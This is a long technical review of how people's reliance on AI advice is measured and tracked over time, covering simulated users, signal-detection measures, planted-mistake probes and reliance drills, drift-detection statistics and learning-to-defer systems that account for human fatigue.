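*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) argues that even a good match between simulated and real people on some results can't rule out systematic errors in others. A safer method is to correct the simulated results with human data. Suppose simulated users accept wrong advice in 40 per cent of 10,000 cases. In a random sample of 200 of those cases, the simulated users accept it 38 per cent of the time and real people accept it 55 per cent of the time. The corrected estimate is 40 + (55 − 38), or 57 per cent.

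How much this correction helps depends on whether simulated users and people accept advice in the *same* cases. If their answers have a correlation of *r*, the best version of the correction is equivalent to testing about 1/(1 − *r*²) times as many people. With a correlation of 0.5, testing the 200 people is equivalent to testing 267. This is a modest gain, and the developer still has to find 200 people to try the system.

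### A population of simulated users

Real users also watch one another. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Ahana Biswas (2026) simulates 400 people who repeatedly choose between solving a task alone, accepting an AI's answer unchecked, and checking it. They find out for certain whether the AI was right only when they check, and they overrate unchecked answers. Each person chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(10*U), where *U* is the gain they expect from it.

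The crucial assumption is *social proof*, where accepting answers unchecked becomes more attractive when colleagues do it. If a share *π* of someone's colleagues did so last time, *U* for that option rises by *sπ*. When the AI was poor and the tasks were hard, raising *s* from 0 to 0.6 cut the share of answers that people checked from 29 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Without social proof, learning from colleagues' experiences made people's levels of trust more similar but left average over-reliance almost unchanged.

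It is unsurprising that the simulated people stopped checking, because when *s* is 0.6 and all of someone's colleagues accept answers unchecked, social proof multiplies the odds of accepting rather than checking by exp(6), or about 400. The simulation shows what would happen if people imitated each other that strongly, but it contains no data on whether they do. Ahana Biswas offers the results as hypotheses for experiments, and checks the model only against broad patterns, such as people losing trust in a poor AI after seeing its errors.

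The advice for designers needs the same caution. Showing simulated people that their colleagues check answers raised the rate of checking from 4 per cent to 100, while making checks easier raised it only to 12. But the simulation gave visible checking a strength of 1.0 and the social proof it had to overcome a strength of 0.3. At a strength of 1.0, visible checking can multiply the odds of checking by exp(10), or about 22,000. A company can't conclude from these results that it should try making checking visible before making it easier.

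### When the test assumes the answer

Tests of deferral systems can be circular in the same way. Tracking changes in a person's accuracy helps only if they affect whether the person or the AI should take a case, so, as Mou and colleagues prove, it adds nothing if the person is always better than the AI or always worse. They tested their method on three invented moderators of hate speech, one of whom followed the warm-up and fatigue formula above. They gave each one an accuracy curve that crossed the AI's accuracy of about 88 per cent, so there was bound to be something to gain from tracking all three.

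To simulate a radiologist, the researchers took the weekly pattern in how closely residents' reports matched the final versions and stretched it so that accuracy ran from 69.5 to 88.5 per cent. Those limits were the worst and best scores of three radiologists across five findings, so the simulated radiologist's accuracy varied within a week by as much as the gap between one radiologist's score on a hard finding and another's on an easy one. This variation was still too small to change who should read the scans. The researchers then doubled the differences between days and multiplied those within a day by three or six, until accuracy ranged from about 50 to 100 per cent. They call the result a stress test rather than an estimate of how real radiologists perform.

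Zhang and colleagues tested their system on "unseen" experts, but most of these came from the same formula with different settings. The exception was a simulated pathologist looking at colon slides, whose performance followed a curve from a 1997 study of mammogram readers. No radiologist used the system. The mammogram readers' rate of correct recalls fell from 78 to 66 per cent over 100 readings, a much smaller fall than in the simulated pathologists used for training, who typically dropped from above 90 per cent to below 70. The mammogram readers may also have raised their threshold for recall rather than become less accurate.

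A fairer test would use one model of people to build the method and a different one to test it, preferably one based on people who had no part in the design. It should also include simulated people whose accuracy never changes, because a system that looks for drift may find it where there is none and take cases away from someone who is doing well.

Simulations can also show how much people would have to change before tracking them helps. An engineer can start with a simulated person who never changes, increase the drift until tracking makes a difference, and then check whether real people drift that much. For the simulated radiologist, a 19-point swing in accuracy was not enough, and none of the field studies of radiologists described earlier found a change that large.

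## Measuring reliance and tracking it over time

To measure how much real people's reliance on an AI drifts, a developer needs a measure that changes when the person changes, but not when only the cases or the AI change. How often people agree with the AI is the easiest measure to collect, but it is a poor one.

### Four measures of the same thousand cases

The person in the earlier example reviews 1,000 yes-or-no answers from an AI, accepts 80 of the 100 wrong ones and rejects 50 of the 900 right ones. They agree with the AI 93 per cent of the time, with 80 per cent over-reliance and 5.6 per cent under-reliance.

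The last two figures can be turned into measures of discrimination and of the decision threshold. The person is now trying to detect wrong advice, and says "wrong" by rejecting it. Let *z*(*p*) be the point on a standard normal curve that has a share *p* of the curve below it. Then

discrimination = *z*(share of wrong advice rejected) − *z*(share of right advice rejected) = *z*(0.20) − *z*(0.056) = −0.84 + 1.59 = 0.75,

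reluctance to reject = −½[*z*(0.20) + *z*(0.056)] = ½(0.84 + 1.59) = 1.2.

Someone who can't tell right advice from wrong has a discrimination of 0. At 0.75, a person shown one right and one wrong piece of advice would pick out the wrong one about 70 per cent of the time. Reluctance is 0 when over-reliance and under-reliance are equal, and it rises as the person becomes more willing to accept all advice.

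The table also includes the two other people from the original example, who follow the AI just as often. A share of 0 or 1 has no finite *z*, so I add half a case to each of their counts before calculating the last two measures.

| | Rejects some of each | Rejects only wrong answers | Rejects only right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Over-reliance | 80% | 30% | 100% |
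| Under-reliance | 5.6% | 0% | 7.8% |
| Discrimination | 0.75 | 3.8 | −1.2 |
| Reluctance to reject | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Pair right | 870 | 970 | 830 |

Agreement is also a poor way to track one person over time. If the first person caught 40 of the AI's errors instead of 20, agreement would fall from 93 to 91 per cent. It would fall by the same amount if they still caught 20 errors but overrode 70 right answers instead of 50. The first change is a large improvement, while the second makes the pair less accurate.

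The over-reliance rate can also mislead, because readers may conclude from it that this person should be more sceptical. With a discrimination of only 0.75 and an AI that is right nine times in ten, the threshold that gets the most cases right is so high that the person would reject about one answer in a thousand, and accepting every answer would do just as well. A person with a discrimination of 2 could get about 930 cases in a thousand right by rejecting 46 wrong answers and 16 right ones. So the first person needs to get better at spotting errors, and until they do, they will get fewer cases right if they reject more answers. This assumes that the two mistakes are equally bad. The first person's present threshold would be the best one if following a wrong answer did about 3.6 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

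### What the person thought first

An over-reliance rate of 80 per cent also doesn't show how many of the mistakes the advice caused. To find out, the researcher needs the person's first answer, given before they see the advice, just as when measuring weight of advice. Suppose the person's first answers were as follows.

| | Already agreed with AI | Disagreed, then followed AI | Disagreed, kept own answer |
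|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (900) | 720 | 130 | 50 |
| AI wrong (100) | 60 | 20 | 20 |

The person accepted 80 wrong answers but had already made 60 of those mistakes alone, so the advice turned only 20 right answers into wrong ones.

Two measures use only the cases where the person's first answer and the AI's advice differ and one of them is right. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of wrong first answers that the person gives up when the AI is right, here 130/180, or 72 per cent. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of right first answers that the person keeps when the AI is wrong, here 20/40, or 50 per cent. Raees and Papangelis found the first measure in ten of the 22 experiments they reviewed and the second in nine, even though both measures date only from 2023.

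In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants were asked for a first answer in at least one study. In daily use, asking for one takes up some of the time the AI was meant to save, and it may change the final decision because the person has already looked at the case and committed to an answer. A developer could ask in a random sample of cases, but people may then rely on the AI differently in those cases than in the rest.

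### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

The thousand cases seem to support opposite recommendations. The pair does worse than the AI alone, which suggests that the person should follow the AI more often. But 80 of the pair's 130 mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests following it less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, find the same contradiction in published experiments. They attribute it to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which does not separate how often a person follows the AI from how well they choose when to follow it.

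They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person takes the AI's answer. In the example this is 150 of 220, or 68 per cent. They then compare the person with an ideal chooser, who sees both answers and picks the better one. It takes four scores:

- The better of the two partners working alone gets 900 cases right.
- An ideal chooser gets 940, by following the AI in the 180 disagreements where it is right and the person in the other 40.
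- An ideal chooser who must follow the AI in exactly 150 disagreements gets 910, because 30 of the AI's right answers have to go.
- The real person gets 870.

The drop from 940 to 910 is the *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The drop from 910 to 870 is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by 40, the number of cases the ideal chooser gains over the better partner, which gives 0.75 and 1.

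An ideal chooser would follow the AI in 82 per cent of these disagreements. By this definition, a person who accepts 80 per cent of the wrong advice is under-relying on the AI. The 82 per cent is a share of all the disagreements, whereas the 80 per cent is a share of the wrong advice only. A developer who knows only the 80 per cent figure is likely to give this person a warning about over-reliance that they would be better off without.

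Guo and colleagues applied the method to three earlier experiments. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. People did follow the AI more often than the ideal chooser, but this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal chooser gained almost nothing from their answers, so there was hardly any complementarity to find. Telling people the AI's accuracy led to a smaller discrimination loss than highlighting words in the review, with a similar reliance loss.

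The ideal chooser is a somewhat unrealistic benchmark. Almost every case in these data is unique, and the main analysis assumes that a case's details are enough to tell which answer will turn out right. This gives the chooser the benefit of hindsight and inflates the discrimination loss, since some errors give no sign that anyone could have noticed. Guo and colleagues also tried a version that groups similar cases and picks the better adviser for each group, and they report that their conclusions held. If nothing distinguished the 220 disagreements in the example, the best policy would be to follow the AI in all of them. Someone who followed it in 150 of them at random would get about 855 cases right, so the person who gets 870 has some ability to choose when to follow it.

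All these measures need a correct answer to each case. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that a chatbot's answer can be partly right, or a matter of opinion. If someone asks whether to leave their job and does what the chatbot suggests, the case doesn't fit any of the cells above. They also counted reports of over-reliance in a database of 1,339 AI incidents, using three language models that had to agree on each label. The number of reports has grown as people use AI more, while their share of all incidents has stayed fairly steady over the decade. Such counts can show that over-reliance does harm, but not how often, because nobody files a report when someone accepts an answer and all goes well.

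### Planted guns and planted mistakes

In daily use, the correct answer often arrives late or never. A probe gets round this, because whoever inserts it knows the answer.

For decades, airports have tested screeners with artificial threats. While a screener watches X-ray images of real luggage, software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to a passenger's bag. A screener who raises the alarm then sees a message that the threat was artificial, and one who doesn't sees a message that they missed it. This lets the airport measure every screener's detection rate even though real bombs are rare.

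A screener's detection rate depends on both discrimination, which is how well they tell bags with weapons from innocent ones, and their decision threshold, which is how suspicious a bag must look before they stop it. To separate the two, the airport also needs to know how often each screener stops innocent bags. A screener who catches 90 per cent of planted weapons and stops 30 per cent of innocent bags has a discrimination of 1.8. One who catches 80 per cent and stops 5 per cent has a discrimination of 2.5, and so discriminates better despite missing twice as many weapons.

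Testing how someone relies on an AI requires putting a mistake in its advice, whereas the planted gun tests how someone searches. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* that organisations do this at work, much as companies send their own staff fake scam emails. In a *reliance drill*, an investigator secretly makes the AI's advice worse and checks whether the user notices. As a demonstration, Hunter and colleagues told GPT-4o mini, a language model, to mislead the user with a short and convincing explanation. When asked which heart disorder goes with a particular sound in the chest, it answered aortic stenosis instead of atrial septal defect, the correct answer.

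Hunter and colleagues would count someone as over-reliant only if they follow advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. A medical student who could not have answered the heart question without help might fail the drill and still not be over-reliant in this sense. The investigator therefore needs to know how people do on similar cases without the AI. Hunter and colleagues leave some of this to judgement, and suggest planting mistakes of varying severity when nobody can say in advance how bad a mistake must be before the person should have done the work alone.

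A planted mistake can also do real damage. In Hunter and colleagues' example, doctors edit and send AI-drafted emails to patients, so someone has to stop a bad email before it goes out. When nobody could be sure of stopping the mistake in time, as in the control of nuclear weapons, they would run drills only in a separate training environment, which is safer but less realistic. They also warn that staff may become anxious, may overcorrect and reject good advice, or may switch to an outside chatbot that nobody monitors. They recommend explaining the drill to people afterwards and starting with a simple warning for those who fail. The paper proposes these drills but reports no trial, so it is unknown how well they work in an organisation.

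### Two probes to find an over-relier

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*. They had 147 online participants spend 20 minutes prescribing medicines to fictional aliens. Each case was a logic puzzle, with a list of symptoms and rules linking them to medicines. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent.

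During the first ten minutes, every fourth puzzle was a probe with a wrong recommendation. The probes were easy or hard, and the advice appeared before or after the participant's first answer. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of these four combinations. They divided the participants at the midpoint into over-reliers and the rest, according to how often each had accepted a recommendation that was not the best.

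The answer to even one probe helped predict which group a person was in. Easy probes worked better than hard ones. This makes sense, because even a careful person may accept the wrong medicine on a hard puzzle, but only someone who isn't checking will accept it on an easy one. Whether the advice came before or after the first answer made no significant difference. Two easy probes with the advice shown after the first answer did best, putting 92 per cent of people in the correct group after about six minutes. Adding response times, personality scores and how often people followed the AI overall did not improve the prediction.

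I would not expect 92 per cent elsewhere. The researchers compared four kinds of probe and carried the best forward. If about the same number of people saw each kind, only some 37 saw that one, and 34 of 37 is compatible with a true figure anywhere from 79 to 97 per cent. The result is also partly circular. Swaroop and colleagues describe it as predicting how people behave on later puzzles, but they define the two groups by over-reliance on all the puzzles in the first ten minutes, which seems to include the two probes used to make the prediction. At the pace they report, a person would have met perhaps seven suboptimal recommendations in that time, about three of them probes.

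Two probes can reliably separate over-reliers from everyone else only if the two groups accept wrong advice at very different rates. If over-reliers accept 80 per cent of easy wrong advice and everyone else accepts 10 per cent, a rule that labels anyone who accepts at least one probe an over-relier classifies 88 per cent of people correctly. If the rates are 60 and 30 per cent, it classifies 67 per cent correctly. Even a good result shows only which people rely on the AI more than others, not whether one person's reliance has increased. In a second study, the researchers used the probes to choose what advice each person saw.

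### Showing the same case twice

When a judgement has no correct answer to check against, a researcher can show the person the same case again later without telling them it is a repeat. If they judge it differently the second time, the case can't be the reason.

In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied how research papers on language technology overuse the phrase "rather than", which they connect with AI-written text. Two of the researchers each read 1,000 uses of the phrase, without knowing where they came from, and marked whether each one annoyed them. They labelled the uses in two batches on different days. In each batch, 40 early items appeared again later under new identifiers.

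One annotator gave the same label each time to 61 of the 80 repeated items (76 per cent), and the other to 67 (84 per cent). These figures are high partly because most uses annoyed nobody. The two annotators agreed with each other on 74 per cent of items, but their kappa of 0.18 implies that they would have agreed on about 68 per cent by chance.

Drift shows up as more label changes in one direction than the other. The number of changes alone doesn't measure it, because a person who wavers at random will change many labels without moving in any direction. The first annotator changed three items to "annoying" and four away from it, which is consistent with noise. The second changed two to "annoying" and none away. Zamaraeva and colleagues tested both patterns and found no significant drift, but the second annotator's two changes were too few to produce a significant result. Even when all the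 changes go the same way, this test requires at least six for significance at the 5 per cent level.

Other figures in the same study do give some evidence of drift. Among uses from 2026 papers, the second annotator found 5.6 per cent annoying in the first batch and 10.0 per cent in the second. The repeated items could not reveal this change, because each was repeated within its own batch and the change seems to have happened between days. The first annotator's rate was about 11.5 per cent in both batches and 17.9 per cent in a later set of items, and this annotator also reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase. Neither change is conclusive, since the second annotator's increase is on the edge of what chance would produce and the first annotator's later set included text written by AI models. A team could detect drift between days by repeating items from earlier days.

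Repeating cases also can't reveal a constant bias, however the repeats are scheduled. A labeller who always scores confident answers half a point too high will do so both times and look consistent. Labellers may also remember a case, which makes them look more consistent than they are.

### Three ways to follow a stream of probes

Raees and Papangelis note that few researchers have studied how reliance develops over time, and most studies report one figure for a whole session. A developer who runs probes regularly can update an estimate of reliance after each one. Let *xₜ* be 1 if the person accepts the wrong advice in probe *t* and 0 if they reject it.

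An exponential *moving average* moves the old estimate a fixed part of the way towards each new result:

*rₜ* = (1 − *a*)*rₜ₋₁* + *a·xₜ*.

If *a* is 0.1 and the person's over-reliance jumps from 30 to 50 per cent, the moving average covers half the distance in about seven probes. But even if the person stays at 30 per cent, the average will fluctuate between roughly 10 and 50. Reducing *a* to 0.02 narrows this range to between about 20 and 40, but the average then takes 34 probes to cover half the jump. A moving average blurs sudden changes and always lags behind gradual ones.

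A *cumulative sum* adds up evidence of a change until there is enough to raise an alarm:

*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ₋₁* + *xₜ* − *k*), with an alarm when *Sₜ* reaches *h*.

The constant *k* lies between the normal rate of over-reliance and a worrying one. With *k* = 0.4, each acceptance adds 0.6 to the sum and each rejection subtracts 0.4. At 30 per cent over-reliance the sum tends to fall back to zero, and at 50 per cent it climbs by an average of 0.1 per probe. If the alarm threshold *h* is 4, a jump from 30 to 50 per cent sets off the alarm after an average of 32 probes, while a person who stays at 30 per cent sets it off about once every 445 probes.

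The alarm depends on knowing the person's usual rate. Someone whose usual rate is 45 per cent would set it off repeatedly without any change in behaviour. A rise from 30 to 38 per cent might go unnoticed for a very long time, because the sum would still tend to fall. Detecting a change in the other direction, such as a person starting to reject more of the AI's correct advice, requires a second sum and probes where the advice is right.

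A *state filter* uses a model like the hidden Markov model of trust described earlier. Suppose a person is either careful, accepting 30 per cent of wrong advice, or careless, accepting 50 per cent, and has a 1 per cent chance of switching between these states before each probe. If *p* is the probability that they are careless, the filter first allows for a switch:

*p′* = 0.99*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*).

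It then multiplies the odds *p′*/(1 − *p′*) by 0.5/0.3 if the person accepts the wrong advice and by 0.5/0.7 if they reject it. Starting from 5 per cent, one acceptance raises the probability to 9.5 per cent, while one rejection lowers it to 4.3 per cent. The filter's probability is more useful than an alarm for deciding what to do next, and the filter can take in other evidence, such as how long the person looked. But it includes only the states that its designer chose. If someone gets angry with the AI and rejects everything, the filter will assign a growing probability to their being careful.

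None of the three can detect a lapse that falls between probes, as the 20-image lapse of the online worker described earlier easily could.

### How many probes it takes

To compare two periods, such as March and April, the developer can calculate the number of probes in advance. If over-reliance is *p₁* in the first period and *p₂* in the second, and *p̄* is their average, each period needs

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*))]² / (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

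probes with wrong advice. This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. For a rise from 30 to 50 per cent, the top of the fraction is (1.36 + 0.57)², or 3.72, and the bottom is 0.04, so *n* is 93. For a rise from 30 to 40 per cent, it is 356.

Without probes, the developer has to wait for the AI to make mistakes on its own. Collecting 93 mistakes per period takes about 930 ordinary cases if the AI errs in one case out of ten, and about 9,300 if it errs in one out of a hundred. Somebody also has to establish the correct answer in each case to find the mistakes.

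Probes are quicker, but 93 is still a lot for one person. At one probe in every 20 cases, 93 probes require 1,860 cases per period. A radiologist who took 55 seconds over each case would need 28 hours of reading, and their reliance could change several times before all 93 probes were done. The formula also treats every probe as independent, but people's lapses come in clusters, so the true number is probably higher.

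The cumulative sum appeared to need only 32 probes, but it assumes that the normal rate is known to be 30 per cent, while the comparison of two months has to estimate both rates. A single test would need 44 probes if the normal rate were known. The cumulative sum can also raise an alarm as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but it will produce occasional false alarms for as long as it runs.

A company with a hundred users could detect a 20-point rise across the group by giving each user one probe a month, though it would learn nothing useful about any individual. That is fine for many purposes, because a group-wide rise usually calls for changing the system rather than speaking to individual employees.

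### Is it the person, the cases or the model?

A person's measured over-reliance may rise without any change in their behaviour, because the AI's mistakes have become harder to spot. Suppose someone accepts 20 per cent of the AI's obvious mistakes and 50 per cent of its subtle ones, and two-thirds of its mistakes are obvious. Their over-reliance, measured as the share of all its mistakes they accept, is 30 per cent. The developer then releases a better model that makes fewer obvious mistakes, so that only a third of its mistakes are obvious. If the person still accepts the same share of each kind, their over-reliance rises to 40 per cent.

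Harder cases could have the same effect, and so could a change in how the model expresses itself. The Rel-A.I. study suggests that an update that makes a model sound more confident could suddenly increase how often people accept its answers.

Keeping the probes constant removes most of this confusion. If each month has the same mix of obvious and subtle mistakes, worded in the same way, a change in how often a person accepts them comes from the person. If acceptance rises only for the model's own mistakes, the cause is more likely to be the cases or the model. If people would recognise a repeated probe, the developer can prepare several of similar difficulty, test them on other people first, and assign them to months at random. Zamaraeva and colleagues shuffled their items for a similar reason, so that a trend within a batch couldn't come from the later items being different.

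Another useful check for labelling is to give the same new cases to people who have not worked on the task. If both the experienced labellers and the newcomers mark April's chatbot answers lower than March's, the answers probably got worse. If only the experienced labellers do, their standards have probably changed, although newcomers also have to learn the job.

Even if the probes stay constant, the developer still has to interpret any change in how often people accept planted mistakes. If the model has become more accurate, a person who notices this will check it less and accept more planted mistakes. This is a real change in behaviour, but it may be the right one, as the calculation of when checking is worthwhile showed. Fatigue would cause the same rise, so to tell the two apart, the developer would have to see whether acceptance falls again after a rest, or ask people how accurate they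 think the model is.

### When people notice the probes

People may recognise a probe because the planted mistake is too obvious, differs in style from the AI's usual mistakes, or repeats one from last month. Suppose somebody accepts 80 per cent of the AI's wrong advice but recognises 60 per cent of the probes and rejects those. They will accept 80 per cent of the remaining 40 per cent, so their measured over-reliance will be 32 per cent instead of 80. The people who appear most careful may therefore just be the best at spotting probes.

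Easy probes, which did best in the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, are probably the most exposed to this. They are good at finding people who don't read the advice at all, but less informative about whether someone would catch the subtle mistakes a good model still makes. Harder probes would show that, but they are worse at telling people apart.

Probes can also change the behaviour they measure. If an AI gives wrong advice in 10 per cent of cases, replacing one case in 20 with a planted mistake raises that share to 14.5 per cent. If it errs in 1 per cent of cases, the share rises to about 6 per cent. A person who notices that the AI is wrong six times as often should check it more, and will then look more careful than they would be without the probes. They may also conclude that the AI is worse than it is and start to reject good advice, which would reduce over-reliance but increase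 under-reliance.

Sometimes that effect is intended. Swaroop and colleagues distinguish their probes from *catch trials*, which show people a wrong suggestion to keep them alert. Planted weapons in airports both measure screeners' performance and keep them alert, because screeners learn straight away whether they missed one. But the airport is then measuring how well they search when weapons turn up regularly and they are told about every miss. They may do worse in a week with few planted weapons. A developer who wants to know how people behave without reminders has to withhold the feedback until the measurement is over and make sure that nobody acts on the planted advice in the meantime.

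The best way to check the probes is to compare how often people accept them with how often they accept the AI's genuine mistakes. A biopsy, an appeal or a program crash eventually reveals some of these. If people accept 30 per cent of planted mistakes and 70 per cent of similar genuine ones, they are recognising the planted ones, or the planted ones are too easy to spot. As before, the comparison needs many genuine mistakes, but a developer can collect them from all users over a year. The mistakes that are discovered must also be typical of the rest, which they won't be if outcomes are known only for the cases that the AI handed to a person.

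## Deciding who handles a case as the person's accuracy changes

A developer who has measured a person's accuracy can use it to decide which cases that person gets. In *learning to defer*, engineers train a classifier, which picks a label for each case, together with a rule that either accepts this label or hands the case to a person.

### The rule and how a system learns it

As in the opening section, let *m(x)* be the model's label for a case with features *x*, and *h(x)* the person's. The correct label is *y*, and *r(x)* is 1 if the system hands the case over and 0 if it keeps it. Training tries to minimise the average of

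(1 − *r(x)*)·[*m(x)* ≠ *y*] + *r(x)*·[*h(x)* ≠ *y*],

where each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. The classifier's mistakes count only on the cases it keeps, so it can afford to be bad at cases that the person handles well.

The best possible rule is to defer to the person whenever they are at least as likely as the classifier to be right about the case. A radiologist who is right 90 per cent of the time overall may still be a worse choice than the classifier for a faint fracture.

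Engineers can't train a network directly on a count of mistakes, because a tiny change to the network usually leaves the count the same and so doesn't show which way to go. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) got round this by giving the network one output for each label and an extra one for "defer", which together add up to 1. In every training case, the network learns to raise the output for the correct label. If the person was right, it also learns to raise the output for "defer". When the classifier's best label has a probability *c* of being right and the person has a probability *a*, the two outputs settle at

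*c*/(1 + *a*) for the label and *a*/(1 + *a*) for deferral,

so the larger output belongs to whoever is likelier to be right.

Suppose the classifier is 85 per cent likely to be right and the person 92 per cent. The outputs are 0.44 for the label and 0.48 for deferral, so the person gets the case. If the person tires and their accuracy falls to 78 per cent, the outputs become 0.48 for the label and 0.44 for deferral, so the classifier handles an identical case. A system trained on the person's average accuracy can't make this switch.

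The benefit of the switch depends on how the classifier's confidence varies from case to case. Suppose the person is 92 per cent accurate half the time and 78 per cent accurate the other half. If the classifier's confidence is 85 per cent on every case, a system that follows the person's changes gets 88.5 per cent of cases right, while one that uses only the person's average accuracy gets 85 per cent right.

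In practice, a classifier's confidence varies from case to case, which makes the gain from tracking the person's accuracy smaller. Suppose that a fifth of cases have confidence spread evenly between 78 and 92 per cent. A system that uses only the person's average accuracy, 85 per cent, hands over every case below that level. When the person's accuracy is 92 per cent, the system should also hand over the cases between 85 and 92, which are a tenth of the total and on which the person is better by an average of 3.5 points. When the person's accuracy is 78 per cent, it should keep the cases between 78 and 85, for the same average gain. Tracking a 14-point swing in the person's accuracy therefore improves the system's accuracy by about 0.35 points (a tenth of 3.5).

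More generally, if *f* is the density of cases around the threshold (here 0.2/0.14) and *v* is the variance of the person's accuracy over time, the gain is about *fv*/2. Doubling the size of the drift in accuracy therefore quadruples the gain. Small drifts are hardly worth tracking, and an experimenter who exaggerates the drift will exaggerate the gain much more.

### Saving the person for hard cases

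Giving each case to whichever of the person and the classifier is more likely to get it right isn't always best if handling one case makes the person less accurate on the next. Suppose a person is right 95 per cent of the time on the first case they handle and 75 per cent after that. Two cases arrive, and the classifier is 90 per cent sure of the first and 60 per cent sure of the second. The case-by-case rule gives both to the person, who is more accurate on each (95 per cent against 90, then 75 against 60), and an average of 1.70 cases are decided correctly. If the classifier decides the first case instead, the person is still 95 per cent accurate on the second, and the average rises to 1.85.

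Zhang and colleagues built a system that can plan this way. At each step it receives as input the current case and the person's workload, which rises by one each time the system defers a case to them. The system earns a point for every correct decision, its own or the person's, and learns by trial and error to collect as many points as possible over a session of 100 or 200 cases.

The developer also sets a lower and an upper limit on the person's share of the cases. During training, the system is penalised for each deferral to the person, and this penalty keeps growing while it defers too often. A second penalty grows in the same way while it defers too rarely. To have the system decide about 40 per cent of cases itself, for example, the researchers set the limits at 55 and 65 per cent.

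They tested the system on photographs of everyday things in 100 categories (CIFAR-100), images of colon tissue, microscope images of mouse bone, and photographs labelled by emotion. They simulated the people with the warm-up and fatigue formula described earlier, and compared the system with four deferral methods that treat a person's accuracy as constant. Each score below is the accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage, from a person deciding everything to the AI deciding everything.

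| Images | Best rival | Workload-aware system |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 71.0 | 74.0 |
| Colon tissue | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| Emotions | 63.3 | 64.4 |
| Mouse bone | 84.6 | 86.1 |

On CIFAR-100, they also tried three kinds of simulated person. One stayed above 80 per cent accuracy, one tired at a normal rate, and one dropped from above 90 per cent to below 50 within 80 cases. They trained each system either on a wide mixture of people or only on the kind of person it would be tested with.

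| Simulated person | Trained on a mixture: best rival / workload-aware | Trained on this kind: best rival / workload-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly tires | 77.3 / 79.7 | 78.8 / 79.6 |
| Tires normally | 71.6 / 76.2 | 73.1 / 76.9 |
| Tires fast | 67.5 / 71.7 | 67.4 / 72.4 |

For the person who hardly tires, the advantage shrinks from 2.4 points to 0.8 once the rivals are trained on that kind of person. Most of the original advantage therefore came from training the rivals on other kinds of people, rather than from planning around fatigue. Zhang and colleagues also found that dividing the work between the AI and a person who hardly tires was no better than using only one of them, whereas with people who tired, a mixture beat both.

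The rival systems had neither a count of the person's workload nor the ability to plan ahead, so the tables can't show which of these mattered. To help separate the two, the researchers gave one rival a memory and an estimate of the workload but kept its ordinary training. It improved when the person got few cases and became worse when the person got many, and the full system beat it at every level of coverage, which is some evidence that planning helps. A more telling comparison would be with a simple rule that defers to the person when their expected accuracy at the current workload exceeds the classifier's confidence, but the researchers didn't include one.

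The system receives no feedback on whether the person's answers were right. It tracks only how many cases they have handled, so it treats someone who tires quickly the same as someone who tires slowly. Its success with unfamiliar people reflects something closer to a sensible policy for the average person, though Zhang and colleagues present it as adaptation. Because the simulated people don't recover within a session, the system can learn to save someone's energy but not when to give them a rest.

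### Following the person's record

Mou and colleagues use the person's results instead of a count of their cases. Their system passes each case through a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of what has happened so far. Along with each new case, the network receives a 1 if the person's last known answer was right and a 0 if it was wrong. The system gets these results only for cases it defers to the person, so when it handles a case itself, the input stays at the last known result.

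They compared it with a simpler version that has no information about the person's answers, only a separate deferral output for each step of the session. This version can learn, for example, that the person does well at step 10 and poorly at step 40. They also compared both versions with an ordinary deferral system that ignored time.

The main test ran 50-step sessions using CIFAR-10 images and simulated versions of the three online workers whose accuracy had dropped. The table shows the percentage of images each system got right.

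| Worker | Ignores time | Timetable | Recurrent network | Recurrent network without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.4 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 93.3 |
| 1004 | 91.5 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 93.6 |
| 54 | 93.9 | 94.9 | 94.8 | 94.8 |

The recurrent network scored 0.9 to 3.3 points higher than the system that ignored time. The largest gain was for worker 454, whose accuracy fell sharply after about step 30. The network sent this worker more images before the drop and fewer after it, while the system that ignored time used the same rule throughout.

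When the researchers replayed the workers' real answers, the gains were 3.8 points for worker 454 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 6.0), 1.8 points for worker 1004 (0.5 to 3.3) and 0.8 points for worker 54 (−0.3 to 1.9). The gain for worker 54 could be due to chance. This replay doesn't test the system on a new day's drift.

Feedback on the person's answers helped very little. Withholding it made results 0.36 points worse for worker 454, with a standard error of 0.21, and no more than 0.05 points worse for the others. The timetable used no feedback and did just as well. If the person's accuracy keeps drifting in the same pattern, the system needs little more than the time to decide who handles a case.

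Feedback should matter more when the person departs from the pattern. To test this, Mou and colleagues lowered the simulated workers' accuracy by 15 points for five steps, at times the systems could not predict. During these dips, feedback added 0.58 points to the recurrent network's accuracy for worker 454, 0.39 for worker 1004 and 0.20 for worker 54. These gains fit what they expected, but the timetable still did as well or better without any feedback. It beat the system that ignored time by 2.8 points for worker 454 and 1.4 for worker 1004, while the recurrent network beat that system by 2.4 and 0.7. For worker 54, both beat it by only 0.15 points.

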